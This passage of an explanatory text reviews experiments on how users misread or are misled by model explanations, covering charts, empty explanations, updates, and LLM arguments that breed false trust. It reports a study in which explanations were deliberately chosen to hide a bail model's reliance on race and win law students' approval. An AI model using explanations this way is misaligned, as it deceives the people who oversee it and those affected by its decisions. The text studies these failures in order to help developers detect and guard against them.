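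2. Collect a second test set from a different source, such as messages written by people who don't appear in the training data. Without it, removing the tilde looks like a mistake. Decide in advance how much accuracy on the original source is worth giving up.

3. Train an unedited model on the same data and compare the two on the same test examples. Suppose an edit fixes 60 of 2,500 messages and breaks 40. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a gap at least that large would still occur about 6% of the time, so the gain of 0.8 percentage points is not yet convincing. With a model that varies between training runs, such as a random forest, repeat the comparison several times. If possible, also compare it with a model whose users spent the same amount of time labelling examples.

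4. Keep every edit reversible, and store it separately from the original data and model. If the corrected model does worse, the developer can then undo the edits in groups on the development set to find the harmful ones. She will need fresh test data if she has already used the test set to choose between versions.

The procedure also applies to large language models, although the models in these experiments were much smaller. A developer in 2026 can often correct a language model by adding a written instruction, which is easy to reverse. But someone who rewrites the instruction until the model passes 50 development questions may have found wording that works only for those questions. The 2026 experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test whether a repair to one answer carried over to new questions. A developer should therefore test the instruction on fresh questions with known answers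 rather than rely on a model as judge, which may select an answer that fails.

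## How users' mental models are misled or exploited

A user who checks a model carefully can still approve a faulty one if she misunderstands how it works. She may misread a chart or be overwhelmed by information, even when nobody intends to mislead her. Someone who wants her approval may also choose an explanation that omits whatever she would object to. Her mental model, even if correct, can become wrong when developers update the system.

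### People who could see how a model worked

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the intuition that people who can see inside a model are better at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression.

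In the first experiment, 1,250 workers saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also saw the price a model predicted, and a fifth group had no model. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and workers saw either its predicted price alone or its weights as well, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Every version gave the same prices for ordinary apartments, so any differences between the groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

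Workers who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict for ten ordinary apartments, so by that test they had a good mental model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than workers who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed theirs. On average, workers would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's predicted price. Workers who saw the model's weights could have worked out why the prediction was so high, yet their estimates were closer to it than the estimates of workers who didn't see the weights. The apartment has no true price, but workers without a model gave lower estimates than any group that had one.

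The evidence is less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Workers who saw the weights estimated its price less accurately, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 750 workers and prices a tenth as high, produced similar results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them.

### Deciding first and flagging unusual cases

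Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. Workers may also have anchored on the model's prediction, because they had to guess it before giving their own estimate. Those who knew the weights could guess an inflated price accurately and then stay close to it.

In the third experiment, 1,000 workers estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each worker moved with a quantity called weight of advice:

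weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A worker who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between workers who saw the simple model's weights and those who saw only the eight-feature model's output. More importantly, workers who saw the weights no longer did worse than the others on the two unusual apartments.

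Making their own estimate first takes people time, even when the model is right. It may also encourage them to stick to their own answer, which for ordinary apartments was usually worse than the model's. The experiment didn't test this remedy in isolation, because the researchers had also removed the step in which workers guessed the model's prediction.

The remedy may also be less effective for experienced users. In a pilot, workers estimated each price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. The first estimates of those who had seen the simple model's weights were already closer to its predictions, presumably because they had learned its price per bathroom from earlier apartments. Someone who has used a system for months may likewise arrive at the same answer as the system before she sees it.

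The fourth experiment, with 800 workers, tested a warning. Workers did not have to guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights still corrected the inflated prices less than the others did, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the workers also saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates were further from the model's inflated prices, and seeing the weights made no significant difference among them.

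The researchers knew which two apartments the model would get wrong and wrote the warnings for them. A developer would need software to find unusual cases, and that software would miss some and flag others that were fine. In the translation experiment by Han and colleagues, people often replaced whatever the software highlighted, including good translations. The apartment experiment didn't test false alarms, so it can't show how many a warning system could produce before people started to ignore it or reject good predictions.

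### Data scientists and charts they misread

Crowd workers might struggle with a model's weights because they have no training in statistics. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models for a living. They gave 11 employees of a large technology company a model that predicted whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools for explaining models. One tool displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model's own calculation. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the features after a model has made it.

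The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One of them saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category, while ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today. Participants identified about 2.5 of six issues on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

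A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience then asked what the charts showed. Only 5.6% accurately explained the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and only 1.9% on the chart of the whole model. About half didn't understand these axes at all (54.6% and 48%), and many took the scores to be the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Even so, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Many relied on intuition or on the existence of the charts, and some in the smaller study trusted the tools because they were popular.

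About half of the survey participants saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Few people in either group said they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool.

Technical training therefore did not protect these people from misreading the tools. Those who had used machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. One person with four years of experience saw nothing wrong with the rearranged charts, while another with two months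 questioned the jump in income around age 38.

Everyone in the study had charts, so it can't show whether the charts made people more willing to deploy the model. Participants also faced no consequences for giving a favourable rating. At work, they might have asked for more tests, as some did in the survey.

People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP, and they were more sceptical of rearranged charts. Choosing the model that was easier to explain did not reduce accuracy here, since the additive model was right 90.7% of the time and the model behind the SHAP charts 90.4%. On other data, the gap could be larger in either direction. Even the easier charts confused many people, so a developer should also ask reviewers to explain a chart before relying on their approval.

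### Explanations without content

People may also accept an explanation that contains no reason. In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no explanation, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which is no reason to go first.

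Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock nutrition app and 30 people, all with a background in IT. Participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app used her details and how certain it was.

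| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in salads could be due to chance. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups were going to choose salad anyway, all four would end up in the same group about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

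Other experiments found that poor explanations can backfire. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), explanations that didn't match how a person would reason made people underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed an AI's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none.

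These results may differ because people accept a weak reason if nothing about it looks odd, but become suspicious if it conflicts with what they know. It seems normal for an app to ask for someone's weight "because the algorithm takes it into account", but odd for an explanation to highlight a patch of background in a photograph. However, the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how much people already knew, and the Eurovision explanations were meant to be plausible.

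Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. This would show whether the content of an explanation matters, but it requires another group of participants and doesn't help people who already use the system.

### Explanations chosen to win trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately misled people to find out how much an explanation could change their trust in a biased model. The participants were law students who knew at least something about bail. In the United States, judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, and the model predicted who would flee or commit another crime. It relied on race and gender, the two features that students in a survey of 47 most wanted a bail model to leave out. It ignored the two they most wanted it to use, earlier time in jail and missed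 court dates.

Forty-one of the students then took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
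| First explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every case, but willingness to deploy it rose from 9.1% to 88%. Each group had only about ten students, so these percentages are rough and the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance. But the difference between seeing and not seeing race and gender is too large to dismiss, and the students' comments also suggest that this mattered most to them.

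They knew enough law to object to a model that used race, but they had nothing to object to when the explanation didn't mention race. The instructions had warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes. That warning evidently wasn't enough, perhaps because it didn't make clear that a model may be using race even when the explanation doesn't mention it.

An explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons. The usual measure of the match is fidelity:

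fidelity = 1 − share of cases in which the explanation and the model give different answers

Fidelity measures only whether answers match, and two different rules can give the same answers when their features occur together. Suppose the cyclist in the gardening example always signs his messages "Jan ~", and nobody else in the archive uses the name or the tilde. The classifier relies on the tilde, but an explanation attributes its decisions to the name. The two rules sort every message in the archive identically, so fidelity is 100%. The explanation is unsound, but testing on that archive can't reveal this. It would take a message with only one of the two features, such as one from a gardener who types a tilde.

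Similarly, an explanation of a bail model can hide the model's use of race by citing other facts that differ between racial groups. A program that searches only for a simple, high-fidelity description could produce such an explanation by accident, and a reader couldn't tell whether someone had chosen it to win her trust.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried letting six students from the same pool explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. With so few people, the true rate of trust could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. This remedy also requires people to think of the right question, and it needs a tool that the model's owner can't restrict to flattering answers.

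A more direct check is to change one fact in a case, leave everything else the same and see whether the output changes. In the gardening example, that would mean deleting the tilde but keeping the name. This requires access to the model itself, and some altered cases may be too unrealistic to tell the checker much.

### Language models that argue for an answer

A language model can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so it's easy to produce persuasive but wrong explanations unintentionally. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people who can't easily check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates on Prolific, 25 in each of five groups, and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1,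 a reasoning model from 2025. Each person judged eight answers, which the researchers had selected so that four were right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth group read an argument that the answer was right, and a fifth read arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments afterwards.

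The study's main measure is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted them all would have a false-trust rate of 50%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that people judged correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
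|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only opposing arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. People accepted more wrong answers when shown a one-sided argument, but the trace barely changed how many wrong answers they accepted and led them to accept far more right ones. With the summary, they accepted slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Every kind of explanation produced less false trust than no explanation.

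The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each group made about 200 judgments, and a gap as large as that between 53.8% and 60.4% would occur by chance about 18% of the time even if all the judgments were independent. Opposing arguments had the best result for wrong answers, so they are worth testing on more people, but this experiment doesn't show that they work.

Before seeing each answer, people also said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The next table gives accuracy, then false trust.

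| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer at once | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
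| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

Opposing arguments did best among people who thought they might solve the problem. Among people who couldn't solve it, the reasoning trace did slightly better on both measures. People who said they knew the answer were most accurate with no explanation and least accurate with opposing arguments, perhaps because a good argument against a correct answer made them doubt themselves. The figures for this group are the least certain because the researchers chose problems that few participants could solve.

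People also formed false beliefs about where the explanations came from. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the arguments after R1 had finished, so the arguments couldn't show how R1 had reached its answer. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, yet they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings contributes to the problem, because it rewards explanations that satisfy readers.

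Opposing arguments do more harm when the model is usually right. Suppose it gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and people accept and reject them at the same rates as in the experiment. With reasoning traces, they would accept 27 wrong answers and reject about 238 right ones. With opposing arguments, they would accept 23 wrong answers and reject 307 right ones. They would therefore accept about four fewer wrong answers but reject 69 more right ones. People would probably trust such an accurate model more, so the real numbers would differ, but the extra doubt would still mostly affect right answers. This tradeoff could be worthwhile for a drug dose, where a rejected answer means a second check, but not for a crossword clue.

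Palod and colleagues cite earlier studies of other remedies. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources help only if people open them and can understand them. Bo and colleagues found that several interventions reduced overreliance on language models but did not make people better at deciding when to rely on them. A general warning may have the same effect, because it gives people a reason to doubt every answer without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

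### When an update makes a correct mental model wrong

Even users who have learned exactly where a system fails can be misled when developers release a new version, because it may fail in different places. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience. An update can be incompatible even if it makes the model more accurate.

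For example, a classifier sorts 1,000 messages, 200 of which contain a tilde. It misfiles 100 of those 200 and no others. Its user has learned this error boundary, so she checks every message with a tilde, corrects the mistakes and accepts the other messages without checking them. The developer can replace the classifier with either of two updates. In both cases, the user continues to check only the messages with tildes.

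| | Old version | More accurate update | More compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on messages with a tilde | 100 | 10 | 65 |
| Errors on other messages | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the classifier alone | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Accuracy after she checks messages with a tilde | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |

The more accurate update halves the classifier's errors, but 40 of the remaining errors are in messages she no longer thinks she needs to check, so she and the classifier together do worse than before. She could eventually learn the new boundary, but only by discovering some of those mistakes, which she may never do in ordinary use.

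Corrections can have this effect too, because a correction to a shared model changes it for everyone who uses it. One person may remove the tilde to fix the model's errors on her own messages and shift the errors to a type of message on which a colleague has learned to trust the model.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it treats an error the same whether or not the old version made it. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose retraining with an additional penalty for new errors. In a simple version, the developer adds λR to the training loss, as with the penalty on irrelevant features, but R now measures new errors:

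R = Σᵢ cᵢℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the new model's loss on example i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 if it didn't. A higher λ makes the new model more likely to keep the old one's correct answers, but it can also leave more of the old errors uncorrected. In the invented example, the compatible update is two percentage points less accurate than the other one. The other update would be better for someone who never checks the classifier's output, and for a new user who has no habits from using the old model.

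The penalty treats all users alike, although they may have seen the model succeed on different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts it to each user. One test used six groups in place of individual users, including husbands, wives and unmarried people. Choosing a version of the penalty for each group improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 3.9% to 60.5%, but for one group, some versions made the trade-off more than 20% worse. The groups were categories of data, not people with mental models of their own. Developers would also have to maintain a separate model for each user or group.

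A developer can also keep the more accurate update and tell users what has changed. Suppose all 40 new errors are in 150 short messages without a tilde. If the user is told this and checks those messages instead of the ones with tildes, 10 errors will remain, so she will reach 99% accuracy after checking 150 messages. With the old version, she reached 100% after checking 200. If she checks both kinds, she will catch every error but read 350 messages.

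To write such a notice, the developer has to compare both versions on the same labelled examples and find a pattern in the new errors that users can recognise. "Accuracy has improved from 90% to 95%" would be true but could make the user check less, whereas she would know where to look if the notice read "The classifier now misfiles some short messages". Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' warnings appeared beside the unusual apartments, so a notice beside each short message may work better than one read once on the day of the update. But it would appear beside all 150 short messages, 110 of which would be in the right folder.
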